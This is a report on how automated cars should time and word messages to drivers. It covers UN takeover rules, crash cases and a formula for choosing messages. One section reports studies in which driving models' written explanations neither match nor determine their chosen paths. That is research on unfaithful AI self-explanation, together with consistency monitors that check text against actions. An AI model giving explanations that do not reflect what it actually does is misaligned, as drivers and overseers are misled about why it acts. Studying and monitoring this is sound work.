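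Fluent explanations can raise trust without making the car any more reliable. Passengers in Du and colleagues' study trusted a car more when it explained its actions beforehand, and the green line in Wang and colleagues' experiment raised trust in a car that kept failing. People may give a high trust rating because they understand that a car is reliable, or because they like the voice of an unreliable one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure whether people intervene when the car is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

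The aim is calibrated trust, which is high where the car performs well and low where it doesn't. Showing drivers how uncertain the car is can help. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Tove Helldin and others, 59 drivers travelled through snow in a car that drove itself, and some of them saw a continuous display of how well it could cope. Those drivers trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, but they took control faster when they needed to. The faster takeovers are better evidence that the display helped, since lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before.

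Graded alarms give a mild signal for a possible hazard and a strong one for a near-certain crash. People tend to respond to alarms in proportion to the probability of danger they indicate, so grading could keep drivers from ignoring the strong signal as they do most alarms.

Both methods work only when the car can detect its own uncertainty. For example, it can measure how snow degrades its sensors. But if it fails to detect a pedestrian, it shows no box or confidence figure for them, and it may rate the road as empty with high confidence. Wang and colleagues left confidence figures out of their perception display to avoid overloading drivers, so their experiment didn't test whether such figures would help.

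### Explanations written by language models

Older driving software has separate parts that detect objects, plan a path and control the car, so engineers can trace a decision through them. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, contrast it with end-to-end software, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. End-to-end software can drive better, but its decisions are harder to explain.

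Some recent models also write about the scene and their decision before they produce a path. Even when this text gives a plausible reason that could be shown to the driver, it may neither improve the driving nor reflect how the model chose its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two properties and calls text with the second one faithful.

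In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models in October 2026. They changed the meaning of a model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase to allow for the effect of wording alone. They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the model's cameras.

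In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as far, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to meaning, but the effect was still only 14% to 19%.

The text's small effect on the car isn't entirely bad, because the car should ignore text that tells it to steer into a lorry its cameras can see. But then the text doesn't control the car, and a driver shouldn't take it as the reason for what the car does.

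The researchers also checked whether the models' unedited text matched the models' paths in scenes where the text announced a move left or right.

| Model | Scenes where the path ended on the announced side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 (an earlier version) | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

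For the two Alpamayo models, the announced direction predicted the direction of the path no better than chance. The test may overstate the mismatch because it is based only on where the path ends. A car that moves left round a parked lorry and then returns to its lane ends up in roughly the same sideways position as it started.

### How far checks can reach

The simplest check is whether the text matches the car's path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes monitors that run this check while the car is driving and flag or reject mismatches. Such a monitor could stop a car from announcing "Merging right" while it brakes in its lane.

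A model's text can match its path without faithfully reflecting how the model chose that path. AutoVLA's path matched the direction announced in its text about nine times in ten, yet hardly changed when researchers altered the text's meaning. Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. A faithful explanation must be consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action, but a model can meet all three conditions and still choose its path in another way. Consistency checks can therefore rule out unfaithful explanations but can't prove that an explanation is faithful.

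They can still improve a model. Foutter and colleagues trained a program to score five links in the sequence from camera images to description, justification, manoeuvre and path. Rewarding a driving model for high scores made its explanations 4% more faithful than the best existing training method did, and 18% more faithful than training on path accuracy alone did. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model when they edited rare hazards into or out of scenes.

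Editing the scene is a more thorough test, because it can reveal what caused the car to act. If the car says it is braking for a pedestrian, researchers can erase the pedestrian from the images and see whether it still brakes. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named, the new text never mentioned them, but the new path didn't always follow the new text. This test suits a laboratory better than a moving car, because people had to check by hand that each object was gone.

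*Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) rates generated messages to drivers on tone, relevance, length, mental load and likely acceptability. A message could score well on all five and still give the wrong reason for the car's braking.

For now, a car can check an action message much more reliably than a reason message, because it can compare the action with its own planned path. But leaving out the reason isn't a safe solution, since the students in Koo and colleagues' experiment steered worst when they heard only "Car is braking".

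## What do the rules require a car to tell its driver?

Carmakers choose most of a car's messages, but in Europe and many other places the law sets a minimum. An authority there has to approve each model under United Nations vehicle regulations before drivers can buy it. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 driving on motorways, and Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157. The United States and China apply neither regulation.

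### When a Level 3 car must ask the driver to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their own speed within a lane, at up to 130 km/h. They may do this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation's name for a takeover request is a "transition demand". When the request must start depends on the reason for it:

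- For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.
- For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a truck, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
- For a failure that stops the car from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately.

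The car must also ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle their seatbelt. The table shows what happens if the driver doesn't respond. The last row assumes that the car keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use.

| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Stops films and games on its own screens. |
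| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel, and keeps it strong. |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to bring itself to a stop. Changes the warning again, for example to flashing red, and turns on the hazard lights. |
| About 18 s, from 120 km/h | Stands still with its hazard lights on, and won't move off until the driver acts. |

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, follows this pattern. The driver has 10 seconds to take over, and the prompts become more urgent during that time. If the driver doesn't, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency service and unlocks the doors.

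The picture of hands on a wheel is an instruction message. Explanatory text is optional, so a car can meet the rule without telling the driver the reason for the request. The car must, however, record the type of reason in its data recorder, for example a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. The law therefore allows a message no more informative than "Take over!", from which the drivers in Matsuo and colleagues' study learned little.

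### What the ten-second rule covers

The ten-second rule limits how soon the car may give up on the driver. It doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds before a hazard.

For planned events, the rule gives drivers plenty of time. A car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 139 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. So it must issue the request at least 472 metres before the exit, unless it slows down sooner. Covering that distance at 120 km/h takes about 14 seconds, well above the 8.65 seconds that Liang and colleagues derived from earlier experiments.

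The regulation sets no minimum warning time for unexpected events. A car approved for 120 km/h must be able to detect things at least 130 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rate used to set the regulation's detection distances, it needs 111 metres to stop. It therefore has to start braking about half a second after it detects an obstacle at the edge of that range. The average driver takes 2.65 seconds to respond, which is too long to prevent the crash.

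Regulation 157 deals with this by requiring the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver. In Situation A, an approved car would issue the request at once and could brake gently to a stop just short of the obstacle. If the driver took 8 seconds to respond, the car would still be moving at about 50 km/h and slowing down, instead of having already hit the obstacle.

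The one exception to the ten-second wait is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, after which the car may begin stopping immediately.

Regulation 157 is also stricter than most experiments about what counts as taking over. If a driver brakes hard without holding the wheel, they haven't taken over, and the takeover request continues. The driver has to hold the wheel and then steer, brake or accelerate, or hold it while the car confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. When the driver takes over, the car can't switch to a Level 2 mode, which removes one way for the driver to misunderstand who is steering.

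Until it issues a takeover request, the car must keep checking that the driver could respond to one. It must detect at least two signs that the driver is responsive, such as blinking or moving the head, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it must issue a takeover request. The car could therefore take 30 seconds to detect that a driver had fallen asleep, then give warnings for 15 seconds and a takeover request for 10 before it started to stop. At 120 km/h, it would travel 1.8 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the car is still driving itself competently.

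### Warnings to a Level 2 driver who isn't watching

The rules for Level 2 are mostly about getting the driver to pay attention. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), negotiated at the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the deadlines by which a car travelling above 10 km/h must act under the original version, and how far it would travel by each deadline at 120 km/h.

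| | Driver looks away from the road | Driver watches the road but lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s (167 m) | 10 s (333 m) |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 s (267 m) | 20 s (667 m) |
| Order to take control immediately | 13 s (433 m) | None required |
| Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s (600 m) | 30 s (1,000 m) |

Carmakers may warn sooner or skip straight to a later stage. If a car stops itself like this more than once in a trip, it must keep the system off until the driver next starts the car.

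Drivers in Wang and colleagues' silent-failure experiment had only about a second to spare, even without another task. A driver who looked away just before such a failure could therefore hit the obstacle before the first warning, which is due after five seconds.

The driver can also satisfy the monitoring without supervising much. A look back at the road can count after as little as 0.2 seconds. The regulation requires carmakers to deal with drivers who keep glancing up and away, but lets them choose how. Its introduction acknowledges that the monitoring can't detect when a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

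The car must also tell the driver when it is approaching a limit it can detect, "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't specify how long that is. If the car has already reached the limit, it must tell the driver immediately and stop assisting in a way the driver can control. Level 2 has no equivalent of the ten-second rule, because the driver is already supposed to be watching. Carmakers must list the limits that the car can't detect, and so can't warn about, and justify why the system is still safe.

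### Three seconds' notice before the car changes lane

Some Level 2 cars can start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without the driver asking for it. Regulation 171 requires such a car to show the driver the planned manoeuvre at least 3 seconds beforehand, where possible, and the car must not start the manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention.

Three seconds is probably enough for a driver who is already watching and sees a familiar arrow. It leaves little time for anything more complicated, since Bairy and colleagues estimate that even a simple explanation takes about that long to process. Unlike the people who heard Du and colleagues' 7-second notices, a Level 2 driver also has to look in the mirror, decide whether the gap is big enough and intervene if it isn't. No experiment described so far has tested whether 3 seconds is enough to do all this.

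The notice must state the manoeuvre but need not give the reason for it. For a lane change, the reason might help a driver judge whether to object, for example if the car is moving over because of a lane closure but the driver can see that the lane is open.

### How the Level 2 rules are changing

UN negotiators have amended Regulation 171 quickly. *UN R171* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) summarises a proposal to let cars start manoeuvres themselves and omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel. These changes, known as the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). BMW soon became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval under the regulation for a hands-off system (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

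In a hands-off car, most of the second column of the table above no longer applies, and the eye camera becomes the main check on the driver. Having hands off the wheel may affect takeovers as well as attention, since a driver whose hands are in their lap has to find the wheel before steering.

The 02 series, a further set of changes, extends what hands-off cars may do and tightens the rules on driver monitoring. The UN working party on automated vehicles discussed it in January 2026. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version adds uses and isn't meant to correct safety problems, which doesn't answer the question. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that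 letting cars do more would make Level 2 systems too similar to automated driving.

Norway's point is strong because the more a Level 2 car does without being asked, the less its driver has to do, and the more the car feels like a Level 3 car. But the driver doesn't get Level 3's protections, such as the requirements that the car be able to stop for a blocked lane and wait ten seconds for the driver to respond.

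Governments adopted the 02 series in June 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records. Amendments adopted in March 2026 were due to take effect in October, so the June ones will probably apply from early 2027. The working party also sent smaller changes to the earlier versions to a vote in November 2026. One of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), clarifies the timing of checks on whether the driver is paying attention.

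### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

The best-known test of Regulation 171 is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reported in September that the Dutch vehicle authority had approved the system in April 2026 and that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. The Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't see how it judged the system's warnings.

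A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the rollout of Tesla's system unless the company disables its ability to exceed speed limits, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). The original text of Regulation 171 is more permissive. It bans a default setting that keeps the car a fixed amount above the limit, and it requires the car to slow down when it detects a lower limit. But it also requires a visual signal whenever the car goes faster than the limit it has detected, which implies that drivers can sometimes choose to go faster. The Swedish authority objects that telling the driver isn't enough and that the car should not be able to exceed the limit.

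### What binds carmakers in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. None of those standards sets a time for a takeover request or for a warning to look at the road, and most of what exists on the subject is advice.

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on visual distraction cover tasks that drivers do by looking at and touching a car's built-in screens and controls. They recommend that a driver be able to finish a task with glances away from the road that average no more than 2 seconds and total no more than 12 seconds. The guidelines don't cover speech, and carmakers don't have to follow them.

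The guidelines limit how demanding a task can be, while Regulation 171 determines when a car must react to a driver who has looked away. Even so, the difference is large. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres during a 2-second glance, but a UN-approved car may let its driver look away for 167 metres before warning them.

The manual that Campbell and colleagues wrote for NHTSA, which gives advice on wording and loudness, is also voluntary. So a Level 3 car in the United States could legally use a long spoken takeover request, though its maker might struggle to defend that choice after a crash.

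In the United States, carmakers must report serious crashes that involve an engaged driving-automation system, and they must recall cars with safety defects. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla updated the software to add more alerts. Regulators can therefore change what a car tells its driver, but usually only after cars have been on the road for years.

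### China and the new UN rule on automated driving

In January 2026, China was writing a national standard for Level 2 systems, and its representative told the UN working party that it was following Regulation 171 closely. In July, Claims Journal reported that Chinese regulators were considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

In June 2026, governments also adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems in general, numbered 185 in a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping on motorways, and its introduction calls it a first regulatory step. Under a proposed amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a lane-keeping system approved under the new regulation would no longer fall under the old one. If governments adopt the amendment, carmakers will be able to choose between the two regulations, so the ten-second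 rule will no longer be the only route to market for such a system. Governments also adopted a matching global technical regulation, which countries outside the UN approval system, including the United States and China, can turn into national law.

### How the legal times compare with the measured ones

The 4-second deadline for a stronger warning suits the average driver, who has usually taken over by then, but the slower drivers who were playing Tetris in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment would still have been reaching for the wheel.

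About nine in ten of those players would have met the ten-second deadline, though some would not yet have checked the mirror. A driver can therefore meet the legal test, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road ahead, without knowing what is beside the car.

The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's calm experiment took 25.7 seconds to take back control. By then, a car following Regulation 157 could already have been stopped for about 7 seconds. Strong warnings would probably have made the driver quicker, but a few people will always be too slow, and their safety then depends on where the car stops. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while stopping, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder. If it can't get there safely, it may stop in its own lane.

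### What crash investigations show about warnings

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a crash that killed a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. It found that the car's Autopilot steered into the area between a motorway and an exit and accelerated to about 114 km/h before the car hit the end of a concrete barrier. The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on a phone, didn't brake or steer either, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last 6 seconds before the crash.

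Regulation 171 might not save a driver who looks down and lets go of the wheel 6 seconds before a crash. An approved car may wait 5 seconds before its first warning, which would leave the driver 1 second to respond.

A Xiaomi SU7 did warn its driver before it hit a concrete barrier at expressway roadworks in China in March 2025, killing three people. According to data Xiaomi published a few days later, the car was driving at 116 km/h with its Level 2 system on, and had told the driver to hold the wheel about eight minutes earlier. It then warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. About a second later, the driver took over, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier at roughly 97 km/h, 2 to 4 seconds after the warning.

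These figures come from the carmaker, Xiaomi, rather than an official inquiry, and the times are only in whole seconds. If they are right, the driver reacted about as fast as drivers usually do on real roads. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the warning came at most 130 metres before the barrier, and stopping from 116 km/h within that distance takes an immediate response and firm braking.

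Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether the car warned the driver. Popa describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla had to report the crashes to the US regulator, but it blacked out the description of events as confidential business information. The public reports therefore don't show why the cars stopped, or whether the drivers ignored warnings or received none.

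A Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 would leave a better record. It must log each takeover request and its cause, when and how the driver took over, and the start of any automatic stop. National law decides who may see this data. The log stores times in whole seconds, and they can be off by up to a second, which is imprecise when a typical takeover lasts two or three seconds.

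## How can a system choose the message in real time?

The rules leave most of the choice to the car's software, which may have only a fraction of a second to make it. The software can first discard every message there isn't time for, then weigh the benefits of each remaining message against its drawbacks. Saying nothing is always an option, except when the car has to request a takeover.

### Is there time for the message?

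A message passes the time check if:

**w + d + r + b ≤ T**

- **T** is the time available. For a takeover request, this is the time budget. For other messages, it is the time until the message becomes useless.
- **w** is how long the car waits before it starts the message, including the time the software spends deciding.
- **d** is how long the message takes to deliver.
- **r** is how long the driver takes to respond.
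- **b** is the takeover buffer.

If the driver doesn't have to do anything, r and b are zero. For a vibration or a symbol, d is about zero, because experimenters usually time responses from the moment the signal starts.

The buffer is the hardest of these to set. Liang and colleagues divide it into the time drivers spend braking or changing lanes and the spare time afterwards. Drivers who spent less than a second on the manoeuvre tended to rush it, so the researchers conclude that drivers need a buffer of at least 1 second. More spare time led to gentler braking but had no significant effect on the other five measures. The researchers intend their adaptive budgets mainly for takeovers that aren't urgent. A car could therefore aim for a 6-second buffer and accept 3 seconds in an emergency.

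### Is the message worth the interruption?

The car then scores each message that passes:

**V(m, w) = Σ P(s) × [G(m, w, s) − C(m, w, s)]**

- **V** is the value of giving message **m** after a wait of **w** seconds.
- **s** is one possible state of the driver and the road, such as "the driver has seen the queue and is reading".
- **P(s)** is the probability that the car gives to that state.
- **G** is how much the message would help in that state. It is negative if the message would mislead the driver.
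- **C** is what the interruption would cost in that state.
- **Σ** means that the car adds up the results for all the states.

The car chooses the combination of message and wait with the highest V. G and C both measure the change from saying nothing, so silence scores 0 and the car speaks only if some message scores above 0.

This way of weighing messages comes from research on computers. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft designed software that weighed the expected disruption from an alert, such as one for a new email, against the expected harm of showing it later. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* applies the same test to questions. A car should ask its driver something only if the answer is likely to improve the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention the question takes.

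The formula is simpler when the only uncertainty is whether the driver already knows the content. Suppose the message helps only a driver who doesn't know it, and the interruption is equally disruptive either way. If p is the probability that the driver doesn't know, then V = p × G − C, and the car should speak if p is greater than C ÷ G. If G is 5 points and C is 2, p has to be above 40%.

### The three situations

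The times below come from the experiments. The points are invented, because those experiments don't measure benefits and costs on one scale.

**Situation A.** A Level 3 driver is reading, and the car is 7 seconds from an obstacle it can't handle. The average driver takes 2.65 seconds to respond. With a 6-second buffer, the takeover needs 8.65 seconds, so even a silent vibration fails the time check. The car should still send the vibration with a warning symbol, and start braking. With a 3-second buffer, the takeover needs 5.65 seconds, which leaves 1.35 seconds for speech.

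| Added words | Time at 200 words a minute | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 0.6 s | Yes |
| "Left lane free" | 0.9 s | Yes |
| "Obstacle ahead, left lane free" | 1.5 s | No |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 2.1 s | No |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the driver hasn't seen the obstacle. "Obstacle ahead" is worth 10 points if the driver hasn't seen it and nothing otherwise, and 2 points are subtracted for giving either message. The expected value of "Obstacle ahead" is then 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. "Left lane free" might be worth 20 points if it is true and −200 if it isn't, because the driver could steer into another car. If the car is 90% sure that the lane is free, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 − 2 = −4, so the car says "Obstacle ahead". It should say "Left lane free" only if it is more than 95% sure.

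**Situation B.** A Level 3 car is about to slow gently for a queue round the next bend, and its driver is reading. "Queue ahead, slowing down" takes less than 2 seconds to say, and the driver doesn't have to respond, so there is plenty of time. If there is a 70% chance that the driver doesn't know about the queue, and the message has a benefit of 5 points and a penalty of 2, its value is 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, so the car speaks. The benefit might be only 2 points for a Level 4 passenger, who never has to take over. The value would then be −0.6, and the car would stay silent, as passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study preferred during a mild slowdown.

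**Situation C.** Another car has just cut in front of a Level 2 driver, and the software has a message ready, "New route, arriving ten minutes later". The message is worth 4 points. Giving it now carries a penalty of 10 because the driver needs to watch the other car, so its net value is −6. After 12 seconds, the delay that worked for Teh and colleagues, the penalty might fall to 1 and the net value rise to 3, so the car waits.

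Each of these answers depends on one or two inputs, and a change to one of them can reverse it.

| Situation | Answer | What changes | Calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alarm and "Obstacle ahead" | 5 seconds available instead of 7 | 5 − 2.65 − 3 = −0.65 s for speech | Alarm only |
| B | "Queue ahead, slowing down" | The driver has probably seen the queue (p = 20%) | 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1 | Silence |
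| C | Wait 12 seconds, then speak | The driver is watching a video in a Level 3 car | 4 − 2 = 2, now or in 12 seconds | Speak now |

Waiting a fixed time doesn't help during the video because an interruption is about equally disruptive at any moment. The car could do slightly better if a camera can detect when the driver looks up. Suppose the car waits up to a minute, the driver looks up within that minute in half of cases, and interrupting then subtracts 1 point instead of 2. The message's average value would be 2.5 instead of 2.

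The points for the video may be wrong, though. Passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study found a message less disruptive when it was delayed by 20 seconds, even during a video with no planned breaks. If a delay does make a message less disruptive, the car should wait here too.

### Fixed rules

While designing the car, engineers can work through the procedure and store the answers in a table. The car then only has to recognise the situation and look up the message. This is quick, and testers can check every row before the car goes on sale.

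Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, ran two simulator studies to find out what such rules should be. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the takeover request either in their line of sight, as if on the windscreen, or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Participants travelled on rural and urban roads while typing or searching for something on a screen.

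For non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, the researchers recommend giving the driver more time and showing the message on the windscreen. For hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings, they recommend less time and a display lower down. They based these rules on their studies but didn't test a car that followed them. They also measured reaction time up to when the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, which is weaker evidence of readiness than steering or braking. The advice to give less time before a hazard needs particular care, because drivers given less time tend to react faster but brake and steer more violently.

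Rules also need exceptions for conditions such as road shape. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to calm ones. Adding road shape to a table of rules therefore doubles the number of rows, as does each further condition with two values. With ten such conditions, the table has 1,024 rows, far more than researchers could test on people.

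### Models that infer trust and workload

Software can estimate the driver's state and calculate which message to give, instead of storing a message for every case. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020, *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*) tested this approach in an online game about searching buildings, not in driving.

Players searched 15 buildings in each mission. Before each search, a robot reported whether there were gunmen inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but a player in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, and players didn't know this. Its report had one of three levels of detail: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a bar showing the level of danger, or both of these and seven thermal images of the building.

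The researchers used data from 196 people to build a model of two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The model inferred trust from whether players followed the robot's advice, and workload from how long they took to decide. It then chose the level of detail with the highest expected value, using the same kind of sum as the formula for V but also including the effects on later decisions.

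A setting determined how much correct decisions mattered compared with speed. When both mattered equally, the software never showed the images. When correct decisions made up 91% or 95% of the score, it showed the images to players who probably trusted the robot a lot, to stop them from following bad advice.

The researchers tested the adaptive software on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Players made the best decisions when they always saw the images, but they were slower. On both decisions and speed, the adaptive software fell between always giving the most detail and always giving the least, so it offered a useful range of compromises but didn't beat the best fixed level on either measure. With the 91% setting, players made better decisions than with the danger bar alone, but they took longer.

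The game also made detail unusually valuable. When the robot recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so a player who followed the advice lost 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. A player in heavy armour always lost 7 seconds, so anyone with no other information would have done better to ignore the robot and wear heavy armour every time. A driver whose car is usually right has less to gain from checking the evidence.

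One finding may still apply to cars. Players under high workload were more likely to stay overloaded with the bare recommendation than with the danger bar. The researchers suggest that too little information confused them, so the shortest message may not be the easiest.

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers could switch the automation on and off as they passed through construction zones. For most of them, the choice depended on trust, on how risky the drive seemed, or on both. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because nobody had another task. A message that reassures one driver may therefore do nothing for another. The model needs only about eight minutes of driving, but the drivers also had to rate their trust, perceived risk and workload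 during the drive, which few owners would want to do on every trip.

### Predicting what the driver will do next

Sun and colleagues' 2026 adaptive model starts working once the driver has taken over. It adapts its prediction of the driver but does not change the takeover request. The researchers leave adaptive help for the driver to future work.

The model simulates a driver with human limits, who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. The software adjusts these limits until the simulated driver's last half-second of driving matches the real driver's. It then runs the simulation 3 seconds ahead to predict whether the car will crash.

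The researchers collected data from 41 people aged 20 to 35, who each completed 32 takeovers in a simulator. The car approached roadworks at 100 km/h, and drivers had 4 to 10 seconds to slow down and change lanes. The researchers tested the model on 200 takeovers that had ended in a crash. They compared it with the same simulated driver without human limits, and with a simple forecast in which every vehicle kept its speed and direction.

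| Share of crashes predicted in time | Adaptive model | Without human limits | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s before | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s before | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s before | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model was clearly better at predicting these crashes. But every takeover in the test ended in a crash, so a program that always predicted one would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many false alarms the model would give on real roads, where crashes are rare.

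A prediction also has to come early enough to be useful. One second is long enough for the car to say about three words, but leaves the driver no time to respond. In most of these crashes, the car would help more by acting itself. The researchers suggest that it could prepare the brakes or keep control a little longer if the driver is acting late. If the driver is misjudging nearby vehicles, it could remove everything from the display except the most important vehicle, such as a car approaching from behind.

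### Language models that decide whether to speak

Large language models can use a description of the road and the driver to decide whether the car should say anything. They are attractive for unusual situations because they don't need a table row for every case.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini in a simulated city taxi. Passengers could ask the taxi to drive faster, drive more comfortably or stop. The model compared the request with what the taxi was doing, then either explained the taxi's behavior or stayed silent. Its instructions were to explain only when the taxi went against the request for a clear safety reason, for example by slowing for a red light after the passenger had asked it to hurry.

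The researchers judged these choices only by looking at examples. They did not test them with passengers or compare them with a simpler rule. They found that the model sometimes explained small changes of speed, which added little, although it was instructed to stay silent during ordinary driving. In a separate test, the software correctly interpreted 32 of 33 passenger requests, but treated one request to stop as a request for comfort.

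The model also received no information about anything more than 50 metres away. The taxi averaged about 16 km/h, so the model had 11 seconds' notice. At 120 km/h, it would have 1.5 seconds.

In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a language model, GPT-4, with people. The model read a text summary of the traffic, pedestrians, road, light, weather and what the driver had been doing. It then decided whether to persuade a Level 3 driver to pay more attention to the road, and wrote the advice in a friendly tone.

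The researchers first compared the model's decisions with those of three experienced drivers in 30 written scenarios, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with each driver was between 0.66 and 0.72, lower than the drivers' agreement with one another, which was 0.79 to 0.87. The model came close to human judgement, but the scenarios may have suited it because a language model had written them.

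In the main experiment, people used the assistant for 20 minutes in a simulator. For another 20 minutes, they heard fixed alerts such as "Construction zone approaching", regardless of what they were doing. The table shows how many other tasks, such as reading on a phone or reaching for something on the back seat, the 36 people in the final analysis did on average.

| Risk on the road | Fixed alerts | Language model |
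|---|---|---|
| None | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Overall, people did about a fifth fewer non-driving tasks with the language model than with the fixed alerts, and they rated it as more useful. But in the most dangerous section they did nearly twice as many. The researchers call this more even pattern balanced, but a Level 3 driver can safely read on an empty road and most needs to be ready in heavy traffic at dusk. The researchers had designed the advice to sound relaxed and not to stress bad consequences, which may explain why people took it less seriously when the risk was high. They didn't measure how well people took over from the car.

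The best language models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in these two studies and might choose better, but they would still have to pass the time check. A model that took a second to reply would use up most of the 1.35 seconds available for speech in Situation A.

### When the car is wrong about the driver

A wrong estimate does more harm in the time check than in the comparison. Suppose a car has 14 seconds and assumes that its driver will respond in the average time of 2.65 seconds. After setting aside a 6-second buffer, it has 5.35 seconds for a message, so it explains the situation for 5 seconds. But the driver is absorbed in a game and takes 8 seconds to respond after the message. That leaves a buffer of 1 second, the least that Liang and colleagues consider safe.

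The car can avoid this by using a slow driver's response time in the time check. With 8 seconds for the response and 6 for the buffer, no time is left for speech, so the car sends only the alarm. Quick drivers then hear less than they had time for, but they can manage without the speech.

Mistakes in the comparison usually do less harm. If the car in Situation B wrongly infers that the driver has seen the queue, it withholds a message worth 5 − 2 = 3 points. If it wrongly infers that the driver hasn't seen the queue, it gives an unnecessary message, which loses 2 points. Errors matter most when the estimate is close to the 40% threshold, where a small change reverses the decision.

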